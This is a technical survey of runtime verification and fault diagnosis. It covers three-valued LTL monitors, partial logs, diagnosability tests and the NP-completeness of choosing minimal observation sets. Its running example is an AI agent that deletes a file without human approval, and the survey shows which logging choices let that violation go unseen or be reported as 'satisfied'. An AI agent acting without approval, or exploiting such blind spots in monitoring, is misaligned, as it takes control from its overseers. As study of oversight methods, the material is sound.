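# Choosing which events to observe so that temporal requirements stay checkable at runtime

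## Events, logs and conclusive verdicts

Runtime verification checks a running system against a requirement by reading a record of what the system does. A program called a monitor receives the recorded events one at a time and reports that the run satisfies the requirement, that the run violates it, or that the record is not yet conclusive. Model checking, by contrast, examines every possible run of a design before deployment. A monitor checks only one run, and its record of that run is usually incomplete, because some components do not expose their internal events and engineers leave out other events because recording them adds overhead. The choice of events to log therefore determines which requirements a monitor can check.

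Control engineers took up this question in the 1990s for machines whose faults no sensor detects directly. It now also arises for software agents, in which a language model chooses the next action and calls tools to perform it. For example, a simple agent proposes to delete a file (event p), may get approval from a person (a), and deletes the file (d), after which the deletion tool sends a notice (n). The requirement is that the agent must not delete the file before a person approves.

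### Traces, requirements and three verdicts

An event is one discrete thing that a system does, and a trace is the sequence of events in one run. Theorists usually treat traces as infinite because servers and controllers have no fixed end, but a monitor only ever has a finite beginning of the trace. A run that has finished, like the agent's after the notice, continues with silent steps in which nothing of interest happens.

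Engineers often write requirements on traces in linear temporal logic (LTL), which adds a few operators to the ordinary "and", "or" and "not":

- X φ: φ holds at the next step.
- F φ: φ holds now or at some later step.
- G φ: φ holds now and at every later step.
- φ U ψ ("φ until ψ"): ψ holds now or at some later step, and φ holds at every step before that.

The agent's requirement becomes ¬d U a, "no deletion until approval". Strictly, this formula also requires approval to come eventually, so an agent that never deletes anything and never gets approval would violate it. A weaker form of "until" drops that condition. The difference doesn't matter in what follows because a monitor gives the same verdicts for both forms on finite traces, and the example agent always deletes in the end.

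A finite trace may be too short to decide a formula about infinite traces. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL* (Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, 2011) sets out the usual remedy, a semantics with three truth values. After a finite trace u, the formula is true if every infinite continuation of u satisfies it, false if none does, and inconclusive otherwise. The corresponding monitor verdicts are satisfied, violated and inconclusive, and the first two are called conclusive verdicts.

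In a C++ program, a thread that starts before global objects are initialised can cause errors that are hard to trace. Bauer and colleagues therefore monitor ¬spawn U init, which has the same form as the agent's requirement. The monitor has three states. It starts in an inconclusive state and stays there until either event occurs. An init moves it permanently to "true", and a spawn without a prior init moves it permanently to "false". Replacing spawn with d and init with a gives the agent's monitor.

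The general construction translates both the formula and its negation into Büchi automata, which are finite automata that accept or reject infinite traces, and marks the states from which some accepted infinite trace is still possible. The monitor tracks both automata as events arrive. If the automaton for the negation can no longer be in a marked state, no continuation violates the formula, and the verdict is "true". If the automaton for the formula can no longer be in a marked state, the verdict is "false". In the worst case, the size of a deterministic version of this monitor is doubly exponential in the length of the formula. On a collection of specification patterns from real projects, however, the number of monitor states was in the same range as the length of the formula.

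For some requirements, no monitor can reach a conclusive verdict, even with a complete log. One example is "The tool sends notices infinitely often", G F n, because every finite trace has one continuation that satisfies the requirement and another that violates it. Bauer and colleagues call a finite trace "ugly" if no continuation of it can lead to a conclusive verdict. Of the 97 usable LTL formulas in the pattern collection, 43 produced a single-state monitor that always outputs "inconclusive", and logging more events cannot change this. The choice of events matters for the other 54, where a full log can give a verdict but a partial log might not.

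### What a partial log leaves open

Let Σ be the set of all events and Σo, the observation set, the events that go into the log. The projection of a trace onto Σo is the trace with every other event deleted. With Σo = {a, n}, the run p a d n leaves the log a n. (Some observation rules, known as masks, also merge events, so that the log shows that one of several things happened without showing which.)

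A monitor with a partial log u has to consider every run that could have produced it, which means every run with a beginning whose projection is u. The verdict is "satisfied" if all these runs satisfy the requirement, "violated" if they all violate it, and "inconclusive" if they disagree. In *Runtime Verification*, lecture notes covering both monitoring and fault diagnosis, Bollig (2026) describes this in terms of what an observer knows, meaning what holds in every run compatible with the observations. He also proves that conclusive verdicts remain permanent under partial observation, because further log entries can only rule out runs and the remaining ones still agree.

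An event's absence from the log is therefore not evidence that the event did not happen. If d is outside Σo, a log without d fits runs with a deletion as well as runs without one. Even an event in Σo may be missing only because it has not happened yet. Suppose the agent's log records only approvals and is empty so far. The agent may have deleted the file without approval, or it may have only just made its proposal, with the approval still to come.

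A system model, which describes the runs that the system can produce, can turn such silence into evidence. Cimatti, Grosen and colleagues (2024) give an example with clock times in *Exploiting Assumptions for Effective Monitoring of Real-Time Properties under Partial Observability*. The requirement is that a certain signal occurs within the first ten time units and that an alarm does not occur within the first twenty. The monitor cannot observe alarms. It observes the signal at time 0, again between 6 and 7, and again between 15 and 16. Without further assumptions, it can never reach a verdict, because an unseen alarm may have occurred before time 20. But if we assume that no alarm occurs in the first time unit or within ten units after a signal, the three signals rule out alarms throughout the first twenty units. The monitor can then answer "satisfied" at time 16, before the twenty units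 have passed.

Engineers often know enough about a system to infer events they cannot observe directly. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta, in *Assumption-Based Runtime Verification with Partial Observability and Resets*, mention an embedded device whose failure to start is not directly observable, but whose activity light blinks and then becomes steady when the start succeeds. Using the light as evidence requires a model of the device, including the assumption that the light works. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta show that such assumptions can produce earlier verdicts, and can produce verdicts for some requirements that are not monitorable without them. Assumptions can also help when measurements are imprecise. Kallwies, Leucker and Sánchez (2022), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification for Monitoring under Uncertainties and Assumptions*, represent unknown inputs as symbols and use declared assumptions to narrow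 their possible values. Their case studies are car-emission tests and heart-rate monitoring.

The other extreme is the black box, where the monitor has no model of the system and must allow for every sequence of events. Classical runtime verification monitors a black box using a complete log.

### Diagnosable and monitorable

There are two common ways of saying precisely that a log is good enough, and they can give different answers for the same system.

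A system is diagnosable, for a given observation set, if an observer can always tell from the log that a fault has occurred within a bounded number of steps after it. Sampath and colleagues introduced the notion in 1995 for unobservable faults. Bollig writes it as G(e → X^D K P e), where e is the fault, K stands for "the observer knows that" and P for "at some point up to now". The formula means that whenever e occurs, the observer knows D steps later that e has occurred, where D is a fixed number that works for all runs. For a temporal requirement, the fault is a violation of the requirement, which for the agent is a deletion with no approval before it. Diagnosability with delay D fails exactly when two runs leave the same log, but one is D steps past a fault and the other is still free of faults.

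Requiring a fixed bound D on the detection delay excludes some systems in which every fault is eventually detected. Bollig describes a system that, after a fault, may continue to behave normally for any finite length of time before it shows a telltale signal. The signal always comes, but for any D, some run takes longer, so the system is not diagnosable in the usual sense. For a plain finite automaton, with no added condition on what must happen infinitely often, a fixed bound exists whenever every fault eventually becomes certain.

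A requirement is monitorable if, from every log so far, some continuation would give a conclusive verdict. This is a much weaker condition. It guarantees that a verdict always remains possible, and it allows that verdict never to come in the run that actually happens. It also allows all the reachable verdicts to be of one kind, so that a monitor may be able to confirm good runs and unable to report a single bad one. (How to decide whether a requirement is monitorable is a matter for the section on temporal requirements.)

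The literature has not settled on one meaning of "monitorable". Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues compare the definitions in use in *An Operational Guide to Monitorability with Applications to Regular Properties*, and find requirements that are monitorable under some and not under others. They rank the definitions by what each guarantees about the monitor. One of the weakest guarantees only that the monitor reaches a verdict on at least one run. A stronger one, the definition given above, guarantees that the monitor never enters a state from which no verdict is reachable, and a still stronger one guarantees that it catches every violation. They advise choosing a definition according to the monitor's use. A monitor that guards a critical component against bad input has to catch every violation, while one that helps developers find bugs may be worth running even if it misses some. Their hierarchy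 is for monitors that read the whole trace, but the definitions differ in the same way when a monitor reads the whole of a partial log.

Another odd feature of the weaker definition is that adding events to a log can destroy monitorability. Suppose a system begins with either x or s. After s, a certain hidden fault never occurs; after x, it may occur at any time or not at all. The requirement is that the fault never occurs. If the log records only s, the requirement is monitorable, because an empty log can always continue with s, which gives the verdict "satisfied". If the log also records x, no continuation after x gives a verdict, so the requirement is no longer monitorable. The monitor loses no information when x is added, which only reveals that the run has entered a branch where no verdict is possible. Diagnosability does not have this problem, because observing more events can only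 separate more runs from each other. Every set that contains a sufficient set is therefore also sufficient.

### The price of observing, and the problem to solve

Without drawbacks such as overhead, logging every event would usually be the best choice. An online monitor is part of the running system, and Bauer and colleagues ask that it have only a minimal effect on response time and memory use. Each observed event also needs code or hardware to detect it, and a record that someone has to transmit, store and eventually delete.

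Logging events can also reduce privacy. Bollig treats secrecy as the dual of diagnosis: a secret event is opaque if the observer can never conclude from the log that it has occurred. A log that establishes an unapproved deletion therefore cannot hide that deletion from whoever reads it. Leaving an event out of the log does not guarantee its privacy either. In the example, a reader who sees the tool's notice and knows how the agent works can infer the earlier deletion.

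A smaller drawback of logging fewer events is that a monitor may have to keep track of more possible runs. Cimatti and colleagues therefore measured how unobservable events affect the time their monitor takes to respond to each new observation.

Given a system model, a requirement φ and a cost c(e) ≥ 0 for each event e in Σ, the problem is to find an observation set Σo ⊆ Σ that keeps φ checkable at the lowest total cost, the sum of c(e) over the events in Σo. "Checkable" may mean diagnosable or monitorable, and one must choose which before looking for a set. A set that keeps φ checkable is sufficient, and a sufficient set with the lowest total cost is a minimum set. A sufficient set is irreducible if removing any one event makes it insufficient, but an irreducible set need not be a minimum set. Four events give only 16 candidate sets, which one can check by hand, but twenty give 1,048,576.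 Finding the smallest sufficient set is NP-complete in general, as the next section explains.

### The four-event agent, case by case

Suppose that the agent has only two possible runs, p a d n and p d n, each followed by silent steps forever. The run p a d n satisfies the requirement and p d n violates it. How much a log must contain depends on what the monitor may assume and on what counts as checkable:

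| What the monitor may use | Standard | Irreducible sets | Sufficient sets, of 16 | When it reports a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log only, no model | Every violation reported | {a, d} | 4 | At the deletion |
| Log and model | Diagnosable | {a, d} and {a, n} | 6 | At the deletion with {a, d}; one step later with {a, n} |
| Log and model | Monitorable | {a} | 8 | Never with {a} |
| Log, model and step count | Diagnosable | {a}, {d} and {n} | 14 | At the deletion with {a} or {d}; one step later with {n} |

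Observing the proposal p doesn't help in any row, because p comes first in both runs of the model, and without a model it has no connection to the other events. So it is enough to examine the eight subsets of {a, d, n} and count each twice, once with p and once without.

Without a model, the monitor must allow for any sequence of events. If the log omits a, the monitor cannot tell whether an approval came before a recorded d. If the log omits d, the monitor cannot tell whether a recorded a came after an unlogged deletion. Either way, the verdict stays inconclusive forever, so lowering the standard to "monitorable" does not help. If the log includes both events, whichever comes first determines the verdict. The sufficient sets are therefore {a, d} and the three larger sets that contain it.

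With the model, every set without a fails, because the two runs differ only in the approval and leave identical logs when a is not logged. Logging only a also fails, because the log is empty both after the run p d n and at the beginning of p a d n, before approval arrives. However long the log stays empty, the monitor cannot distinguish an agent that has gone ahead without approval from one that is still waiting.

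Adding d to the log solves this, because the violating run is then logged as d, whereas the log of the other run begins with a. Adding n instead of d also works. The violating run is then logged as n, and under the model a notice with no approval before it can only come from p d n. The deletion itself doesn't need to be logged in this case, but the violation is detected one step later, when the notice occurs. Six sets are sufficient: {a, d}, {a, n} and {a, d, n}, each with or without p.

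No event can be removed from either {a, d} or {a, n}, so both are irreducible, and the choice between them depends on logging overhead. Suppose the overhead is 2 for an approval, 1 for a notice and 5 for a deletion, perhaps because a deletion entry must identify every file affected. Then {a, n} has a total overhead of 3 and {a, d} has 7, so {a, n} is the minimum set. If the overheads of d and n were swapped, {a, d} would be the minimum set. A user who needs the alarm at the moment of deletion has to choose {a, d} regardless of overhead.

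With {a} alone, the only possible logs are the empty one and a. After a, the verdict is "satisfied", because approval occurs only in the run p a d n. This verdict is reachable from the empty log, so the requirement is monitorable with {a} under the weaker standard, and with less overhead than before. But when the agent deletes the file without approval, the log stays empty and the verdict stays "inconclusive" forever, even though this is the run people would install a monitor to catch. Knowing that a requirement is monitorable from some log is therefore of little use for judging safety unless one also knows which verdicts are reachable, and in which runs.

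**Counting steps.** So far the log has contained only the order of the recorded events, with no information about the steps between them. Bollig calls this asynchronous observation. In synchronous observation, the monitor receives something at every step, even if it is only a blank. He gives an example of a fault that can be detected only with synchronous observation. In normal runs the observer receives the same signal at every step, and in a faulty run the fault replaces the signal at exactly one step. A monitor that counts steps detects the missing signal at once, but a log that drops the blanks contains the same sequence of signals whether or not the fault occurred.

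For the agent, counting steps makes it sufficient to observe any one of approval, deletion or the notice. Approval can only happen at step 2, so with {a}, a blank at step 2 means that the agent skipped it. Deletion happens at step 2 in the violating run and at step 3 in the other, and the notice follows one step later in each, so the position of either event identifies the run. Only the empty set and {p} fail, which leaves 14 sufficient sets. However, fewer events are needed partly because the steps themselves are not counted as observed events. As Bollig notes, counting steps is equivalent to adding a "tick" event that occurs at every step and is always visible, and a system has to deliver those ticks to the monitor somehow.

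The small sets also depend much more on the model being right. Cimatti, Tian and Tonetta include a fourth verdict, "out of model", for logs that no run of the model could produce. If a monitor with the set {a, n} receives a notice and then an approval, it can report that the model is wrong. But some departures from the model leave the same log as a correct run. If the agent deletes the file before asking for approval, the run is p d a n. On {a, n} the log is a n, so the monitor reports "satisfied". On {a, d} the log begins with d, and the monitor reports the violation.

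Monitors that rely on step counts are even more fragile. If the agent pauses for one silent step after its proposal and then deletes without approval, a monitor that counts steps and logs only event d sees the deletion at step 3, where the model places it in an approved run, and again reports "satisfied". If the agent pauses in the same way in a run with approval, a step-counting monitor that logs only event a raises a false alarm at step 2. Logging {a, d} gives the right verdict in all of these runs without a model. That set also had one of the higher costs in the cost example, so an engineer who picks a lower-cost set has to trust the model instead.

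## Testing an observation set, and why finding the smallest one is NP-complete (1995–2008)

*On the history of diagnosability and opacity in discrete event systems* (Lafortune, Lin and Hadjicostis, 2018) traces the theory of diagnosability to two industrial problems in the early 1990s. Ford wanted to diagnose faults in components such as the exhaust gas recirculation system while the car was running. Johnson Controls wanted to find faulty parts in heating and ventilation systems, where technicians often have trouble reaching them. Both applications had few sensors, so an observer had to infer faults from a model of the system and the available readings.

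Sampath and colleagues (1995) analysed the heating part of such a system, which has a controller, a valve, a pump, a boiler, a fan and a heating coil. The valve may stick open or closed, and the pump or the controller may fail on or off. The only sensors measured the flow at the coil and the pressure at the pump. Sampath and colleagues took these sensors as given and asked whether the readings reveal every fault within a bounded number of steps. Later work addressed how to choose the sensors, which depends on this question because searching for a good observation set involves testing candidates.

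### A diagnoser with delay k

Cassez and Tripakis, in *Fault Diagnosis with Static and Dynamic Observers*, state the question as follows. The system model A is a finite automaton whose events are those in Σ, an unobservable fault f, and a silent event τ that stands for everything else nobody can observe. Given an observation set Σo ⊆ Σ and a whole number k ≥ 0, a (Σo, k)-diagnoser is a function D that assigns 0 or 1 to each log over Σo, such that:

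- D gives 0 on the log of every run without a fault.
- D gives 1 on the log of every run in which at least k steps follow a fault.

A step is any move of the system, observed or not. The system is diagnosable with Σo if a (Σo, k)-diagnoser exists for some k.

An output of 1 corresponds to the monitor's verdict "violated", and it is always correct because D must output 0 whenever a fault-free run could have produced the same log. An output of 0 means either that no fault has occurred or that one has occurred but has not yet been detected. The definition leaves D free to output either value during the first k steps after a fault. In *A Note on Fault Diagnosis Algorithms*, Cassez (2009) points out that a diagnoser could even raise the alarm in that window and then withdraw it.

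The definition also doesn't restrict how D is computed, so a diagnoser exists unless a fault-free run and a run at least k steps past a fault leave the same log, as described in the previous section. Testing an observation set therefore means searching for such a pair of runs.

### Pairing two copies of the system

Sampath and colleagues built the diagnoser as an automaton and checked its loops for any that matched both a faulty and a fault-free loop of the system. Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2001), in *A polynomial algorithm for testing diagnosability of discrete-event systems*, gave the complexity of that method as exponential in the number of states and doubly exponential in the number of fault types. Their test does not build the diagnoser, and its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of states and linearly with the number of fault types. A group at the University of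 Michigan independently found a polynomial test at about the same time.

Cassez and Tripakis give a simpler version with a lower cost:

1. Rename every event outside Σo to τ, so that only the events in Σo remain visible.
2. Make a recording copy of the model, in which each state carries a flag. The flag starts at 0, changes to 1 when a fault occurs, and stays at 1.
3. Make a fault-free copy by deleting every transition labelled f.
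4. Run the two copies together. If one takes an observed event, the other must take the same event at the same moment. Either copy may take a silent step on its own.
5. Look for an infinite joint run in which the flag is 1 and the recording copy keeps moving.

Step 4 ensures that every joint run consists of two runs of the system with the same log. Conversely, any two runs with the same log, one of them fault-free, can be interleaved into a joint run. The recording copy must keep moving because otherwise the fault-free copy could take silent steps forever while the recording copy stands still just after its fault. That joint run would be infinite, but no time would have passed in the faulty run since the fault, so it is not evidence about delay. Cassez and Tripakis handle this with one extra bit that shows whether the recording copy took part in the last move.

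If an infinite joint run of the required kind exists, no delay is long enough, because for any k, cutting the run off once the recording copy has moved k steps past its fault leaves a conflicting pair. The converse follows from counting states. The joint system has at most 2·|Q|² states in which the flag is 1, counting the extra bit, where |Q| is the number of states of the model. If the recording copy can take more than 2·|Q|² steps after a fault, the joint run must pass through some state twice with a move of the recording copy in between, and it can repeat that stretch forever. Cassez therefore notes that a system is diagnosable exactly when it is diagnosable with delay 2·|Q|². For the same reason, if every fault in a plain finite automaton eventually becomes certain, there is a fixed bound on the delay.

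The joint system has size at most 4·|A|², and searching it for such an infinite run (an emptiness check for a Büchi automaton) takes time linear in that size, so the whole test is quadratic in the size of the model. A model with 100 states gives at most 40,000 joint states. Standard model checkers such as SPIN can do the search, and when the test fails they return the conflicting pair, so an engineer can see which two runs produce the same log. If the test succeeds, the same construction gives the smallest possible delay, which is one more than the largest number of steps the recording copy can take after a fault. Cassez and Tripakis compute this delay in quadratic time too, whereas an earlier method needed cubic time.

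The example agent from the previous section is small enough to test by hand. The flag changes when a deletion occurs without approval, and the fault-free copy has only one run, p a d n.

- With {a}, the recording copy goes through p, d and n and then takes silent steps forever, while the fault-free copy waits before its approval. Both logs stay empty, so the set fails.
- With {a, n}, the recording copy can get as far as the unapproved deletion. Its next event is the notice, which the fault-free copy can match only after logging an approval that the recording copy never had. The recording copy is stuck with no further steps, so the set is sufficient with a delay of one step.
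- With {a, d}, the recording copy cannot even take the unapproved deletion, because the fault-free copy has no deletion to offer without an approval first. The flag never changes, and detection is immediate.

### Systems that stop

The tests from 2001 and 2002 assume that the system never halts and never goes through a loop of unobservable events. The version by Cassez and Tripakis allows unobservable loops but requires that every faulty run can continue, so they add a silent loop to each state where the system would otherwise stop.

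Zhang (2026), in *A remark on diagnosability verification*, shows that adding such loops can make a diagnosable system undiagnosable. Suppose a system either has a fault and stops, or runs forever silently without one. The condition "every fault becomes certain within one step" holds vacuously, because no step ever follows the fault. If a silent loop is added at the state where the system stops, the faulty run continues forever with an empty log, just like the fault-free run, so the system is no longer diagnosable. Zhang is criticizing a 2011 paper by other authors, whose test gives a wrong answer on a small automaton of this kind, but the example also counts against Cassez's remark that the added loops leave diagnosability unchanged. Any diagnoser for the model with loops still works for the model without them.

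For monitoring, people usually want the version with loops. If an agent deletes the file and then crashes, the deletion has still happened, and time keeps passing for whoever is watching the log. The silent steps at the end of the agent's runs are loops of this kind.

### Why the diagnoser can be large when the test is fast

The diagnoser can be large even when the test is quick. Cassez and Tripakis build D as an automaton by making the recording copy deterministic, so each state of D is a set of states that the system might be in. The alarm goes off when every state in the set has its flag at 1. A model with |Q| states can produce up to 2^O(|Q|) such sets. The test avoids this growth because a failure of diagnosability consists of only two runs, so the test needs to track only a pair of states at a time, while the diagnoser has to track every run that fits the log.

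The blow-up occurs, for example, in a system that emits the letters a and b in any order. At some hidden moment it starts a countdown, emits nineteen more letters in any order, then a signal c, and then stops emitting signals. The hidden moment is a fault if the letter just before it was an a, and harmless if it was a b. All three signals are observed. An automaton with 45 states describes this system. The system is diagnosable because, after c, the observer only has to check the twentieth letter before it. But c may come at any time, so a diagnoser in the form of an automaton must distinguish every possible sequence of the last twenty letters, which takes at least 2²⁰ (1,048,576) states.

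An engineer doesn't have to store that automaton, because a monitor can update the set of possible states as each event arrives, in polynomial time per update (Yin 2019, *Estimation and Verification of Partially-Observed Discrete-Event Systems*). In the countdown system, the monitor would update a list of at most 45 states and their flags after each letter. The exponential size is a problem mainly if the engineer wants to compute the whole diagnoser in advance, for example to put it in hardware with a fixed response time.

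### From testing a set to choosing one

With a fast test for any given set, the natural next step is to ask for the smallest set that passes. Yoo and Lafortune (2002), in *NP-completeness of sensor selection problems arising in partially observed discrete-event systems*, proved that this problem is NP-complete, and they proved it for three properties. Diagnosability is one. The other two come from control theory, where a controller has to keep a system within a set K of permitted runs:

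- Normality means that every run of the system with the same log as a run in K is itself in K, so the log always settles whether the system is still within bounds.
- Observability means that the controller never has to allow an event after one run and forbid it after another run with the same log.

Normality is closely related to diagnosability. *Active prognosis and diagnosis of modular discrete-event systems* (2025) characterises diagnosability by a condition of almost the same form. If a run continues far enough past a fault, every run with the same log must also contain a fault.

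A yes-or-no problem is in the class NP if someone can check a proposed solution in polynomial time. It is NP-complete if it is in NP and every other problem in NP can be translated into it in polynomial time. A fast algorithm for one NP-complete problem would give a fast algorithm for all of them, and most computer scientists believe that there is none. The problem here is to decide, given a model A and a number n, whether some observation set with n events makes A diagnosable. It is in NP because the paired-copy test checks any proposed set in polynomial time.

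Someone who could answer this yes-or-no question quickly could also find the smallest sufficient number of events quickly, by binary search over n, because adding events to a sufficient set keeps it sufficient. Cassez and Tripakis warn that knowing this number does not yet give the set, and suggest searching through all sets of that size. A fast way to answer the yes-or-no question would make that search unnecessary. One could hide the events one by one, ask each time whether the same number still suffices, and restore the event if it doesn't. The events left at the end form a minimum set. Finding a minimum set is therefore hard only because the yes-or-no question is hard. Giving the events different weights can't make the problem easier in general, since equal weights are a special case.

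### The proof by cliques

Cassez and Tripakis give a shorter proof of the result for diagnosability. A conference version by Cassez, Tripakis and Altisen appeared in 2007 as *Sensor Minimization Problems with Static or Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis*. The proof starts from the standard NP-complete problem of deciding whether a given graph has a clique of n vertices. A graph is a set of vertices, some pairs of which share an edge, and a clique is a set of vertices in which every two share an edge.

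The proof turns any graph into a system. Each vertex becomes an event. For each pair of vertices a and b that do *not* share an edge, the system has a branch in which the fault f occurs, then a, then b, and then silence forever. All branches start from the same initial state, and the system has no other behaviour. The only fault-free run is therefore the one in which nothing has happened yet, and its log is empty.

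Let C be the set of events left out of the log.

Suppose first that C is not a clique. Then C contains two events a and b without an edge between them, so the system has the branch f.a.b. The log leaves out both, so it stays empty forever after the fault. No diagnoser can distinguish this run from the one in which nothing has happened, whatever the delay.

Now suppose C is a clique. In every branch, no edge joins the two events, so they can't both be in C, and at least one of them appears in the log within two steps of the fault. Only faulty runs produce log entries, so any entry proves that a fault has occurred. The system is therefore diagnosable with delay 2.

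So the system is diagnosable exactly when the unobserved events form a clique. A graph with |V| vertices has a clique of size n exactly when some set of |V| − n observed events makes the corresponding system diagnosable. The system can be built quickly from the graph, because it has at most |V|(|V| − 1)/2 branches, each with three states of its own. A fast method for finding smallest observation sets would therefore also give a fast method for finding largest cliques.

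Take a graph with the vertices u, v, w, x and y. The vertices u, v and w form a triangle, and there are two more edges, one between w and x and one between x and y. Of the ten pairs of vertices, five have no edge: ux, uy, vx, vy and wy. The system therefore has five branches (f.u.x, f.u.y, f.v.x, f.v.y and f.w.y) and 16 states. Some choices of what to leave out are:

| Events left out | A clique? | Events logged | Branches with an empty log |
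|---|---|---|---|
| u, v, w | Yes | x, y | None |
| w, x | Yes | u, v, y | None |
| x, y | Yes | u, v, w | None |
| u, v, x | No | w, y | f.u.x and f.v.x |
| u, v, w, x | No | y | f.u.x and f.v.x |

The largest clique is the triangle, so {x, y} is the minimum set. The sets {u, v, y} and {u, v, w} are also sufficient, and removing any event from either makes a fault undetectable, so both are irreducible but not minimum. Someone who starts with all five events logged and drops x first can never reach the minimum set, which contains x, and ends with three events instead of two. This is easy to see with five events, but in a large graph, finding out which early choices rule out a minimum set is the hard part of the clique problem.

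The systems in this proof have no loops except the silent one at the end, no run has more than two observable events, and every fault occurs at the start. The problem is hard entirely because the branches overlap in the events they use, so it stays hard even when restricted to short or loop-free processes.

### Masks: merging events instead of dropping them

So far each event has been either visible or hidden. A mask can also merge events. For example, a log entry may show that a permission changed but not whether someone granted or withdrew it. Formally, a mask is a function M that maps each event to one of the labels 1, …, n or to the empty output ε, where each label is assigned to at least one event. The monitor receives the sequence of labels. If M(a) = M(b) = 1, M(c) = 2 and M(d) = ε, the runs a b c b d and a a d c a both appear as 1 1 2 1.

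One can test a mask M by renaming the events according to M and running the paired-copy test on the result. The minimisation problem is now to find the smallest number of labels that keeps the system diagnosable. A sufficient observation set with n events always gives a mask with n labels, one for each observed event. However, a mask with n labels that keeps the system diagnosable does not always give a sufficient observation set with n events. Cassez and Tripakis show this with a system that has three possible runs. In the faulty run, the fault is followed by a and then b. One fault-free run contains only a, and the other contains only b.

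If the log leaves out b, the faulty run appears as a single a, like one of the fault-free runs. If it leaves out a, the faulty run appears as a single b, like the other. The log must therefore record both events, but it can give them the same label. If that label is 1, the faulty run appears as 1 1 and each fault-free run as 1, so the monitor can detect the fault by counting events.

Merging works here because the faulty run has an *extra* event. In the example agent it fails, because a violation there consists of a missing event. If approval and deletion share a label, the unapproved run appears as 1 and the approved run as 1 1, and a monitor that has seen a single 1 can't rule out that a second is on its way. Merging also fails when only the order of events differs. Cassez and Tripakis describe a second system in which a then b means a fault and b then a means none, and with a shared label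 both runs look the same. (An observer that can switch its sensors during the run does better on this system, as a later section describes.)

The clique proof does not carry over to masks, because a mask may need fewer labels than an observation set needs events. Cassez and Tripakis use graph colouring instead. A colouring gives each vertex a colour so that no two vertices joined by an edge have the same colour. Deciding whether n colours are enough is another standard NP-complete problem.

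The vertices again become events, but this time the system is a chain with one link for each edge of the graph. In the link for an edge between u and v, the system can do one of two things:

- It takes v and then u, without a fault, and may go on to the next link.
- It takes u, then the fault f, then v, and then stays silent forever.

The faulty and fault-free paths through a link contain the same two events, u and v, in opposite order. If the mask gives u and v the same label, the paths look identical. They also look identical if the mask hides one event, because only the other remains. A mask that keeps the system diagnosable must therefore show both ends of every edge and give them different labels, which makes its labels a colouring of the graph.

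Conversely, any colouring gives a mask that works. After a fault in the i-th link and the event that follows it, the log has exactly 2i labels. Only one fault-free run has a log of that length, and its last two labels are in the opposite order. Since the two labels differ, the monitor detects the fault one step after it occurs. So the smallest number of labels equals the smallest number of colours.

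The five-vertex graph above needs at least three colours because it contains a triangle, and three are enough: one for u and x, another for v and y, and a third for w. The corresponding chain therefore needs three labels. Without merging, it would need all five events, because every vertex is an endpoint of some edge.

Masks are harder than observation sets when the number of labels or observed events is fixed. There are fewer than |Σ|³ sets of three observed events, so testing them all takes polynomial time. Fixing the number of labels at three doesn't help in the same way, because deciding whether a graph can be coloured with three colours is already NP-complete.

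Minimising the number of labels makes sense when the labels have to fit into a few bits, or when showing less detail protects privacy. It is a poor goal when the overhead comes from detecting events, because a system with one label for twenty events still has to detect all twenty.

### A limit on the delay changes the answer

A user who needs the alarm within a given time may have to log more events than diagnosability alone requires. Cassez and Tripakis give an example in which a fault is followed by a, b and a again, while fault-free runs contain only a single a or a single b.

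If any delay is acceptable, logging a is enough, because two entries prove a fault. The second entry comes three steps after the fault. If the alarm must come within two steps, the monitor needs both a and b. By then only the first a and the b have occurred, so a log of a alone has one entry, just as in a fault-free run. An alarm within one step is impossible even if every event is logged, because the first a also occurs in fault-free runs. The smallest sufficient set therefore has one event or two, or doesn't exist, depending on the deadline.

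The test for a deadline of k steps replaces the flag in the recording copy with a counter that starts at the fault and stops at k. It then checks whether the counter can reach k while a matching fault-free run still exists. When k exceeds 2·|Q|², the deadline is equivalent to no deadline, so the test without a counter gives the same answer and avoids building a very large one. With this shortcut, Cassez puts the amount of computation at the fourth power of the model's size.

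A deadline doesn't, in general, make the smallest set easier to find. The problem is still NP-complete when the deadline is fixed at two steps, because in the clique proof every set that works does so within two steps.

### Systems with clocks

Many requirements and their models involve real time. A timed automaton is a finite automaton with clocks that it can reset and compare with constants, for example to require that a reply comes within three seconds. The observer of such a system sees the chosen events and the time between them, and must report each fault within a fixed amount of time.

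*Dynamic Observers for Fault Diagnosis of Timed Systems* (Cassez, 2010) gives an example in which a fault leads to event *a*, followed by either *b* or *c*. An observer that logs all three events can report every fault within three time units, but one that logs only *b* can't. In one run, the fault and *a* occur at time 0 and *b* occurs at time 3. In another, *b* occurs at time 3 with no fault before it. The observer can't tell these runs apart from the exact time of *b*, but it could if it also logged *a*.

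Stavros Tripakis had proved earlier that, for timed automata, even testing a single observation set is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. It contains NP, and most researchers think it is larger. Much of the difficulty comes from the clocks. The usual analysis divides the possible clock values into finitely many regions, and under the bound that Cassez cites, five clocks with constants up to 10 could multiply the number of states by up to 384 million.

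Cassez proves that in the timed setting, finding the smallest observation set, or the mask with the fewest labels, is PSPACE-complete, just like testing a single set. The search is in PSPACE because a nondeterministic algorithm can guess a set and test it in polynomial space, and any problem solvable that way is also solvable deterministically in polynomial space. It is PSPACE-hard because the only set of size |Σ| is Σ itself, so asking whether a set of that size works is the same as running the ordinary test on Σ. Without clocks, the test takes polynomial time, but the search is NP-complete.

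Even without clocks, the test becomes harder when several observers each see their own events and must detect faults without pooling their logs. Zhang notes that this version is PSPACE-hard for fixed observation sets, which corrects an earlier claim of a polynomial-time algorithm.

### How much this matters for small sets of events

Because the problem is NP-complete, it is very unlikely that any algorithm finds the smallest set in polynomial time for every model. This result concerns how the worst case grows, so a particular model with a dozen events may still be easy to solve.

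The simplest method is to test every subset of Σ. This takes at most 2^|Σ| runs of the paired-copy test, so the running time is exponential in the number of events but only quadratic in the size of the model. If one test takes a millisecond, testing every subset takes about one second for ten events, about 17 minutes for twenty, and almost 35 years for forty.

These figures are for testing every set, which often isn't necessary. If one tests the sets from smallest to largest and a small one is sufficient, the search ends early. Forty events have only 10,701 sets of three events or fewer, and testing them all takes about 11 seconds at the same speed. The slow cases have many events and a smallest sufficient set that is neither very small nor nearly all of Σ. For these, engineers use approximation and search methods. If events have different costs, one has to test the sets in order of total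 cost instead, and a set with a low total cost may contain many events.

For a system with few events, the size of the model may well be the greater obstacle. Models of large systems usually combine models of their components, and their state counts multiply. Ten components with ten states each can have 10¹⁰ joint states. The paired-copy test on that model could involve 4·10²⁰ states, even if the system has only five loggable events.

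## Finding small or cheap observation sets in practice (2003–2024)

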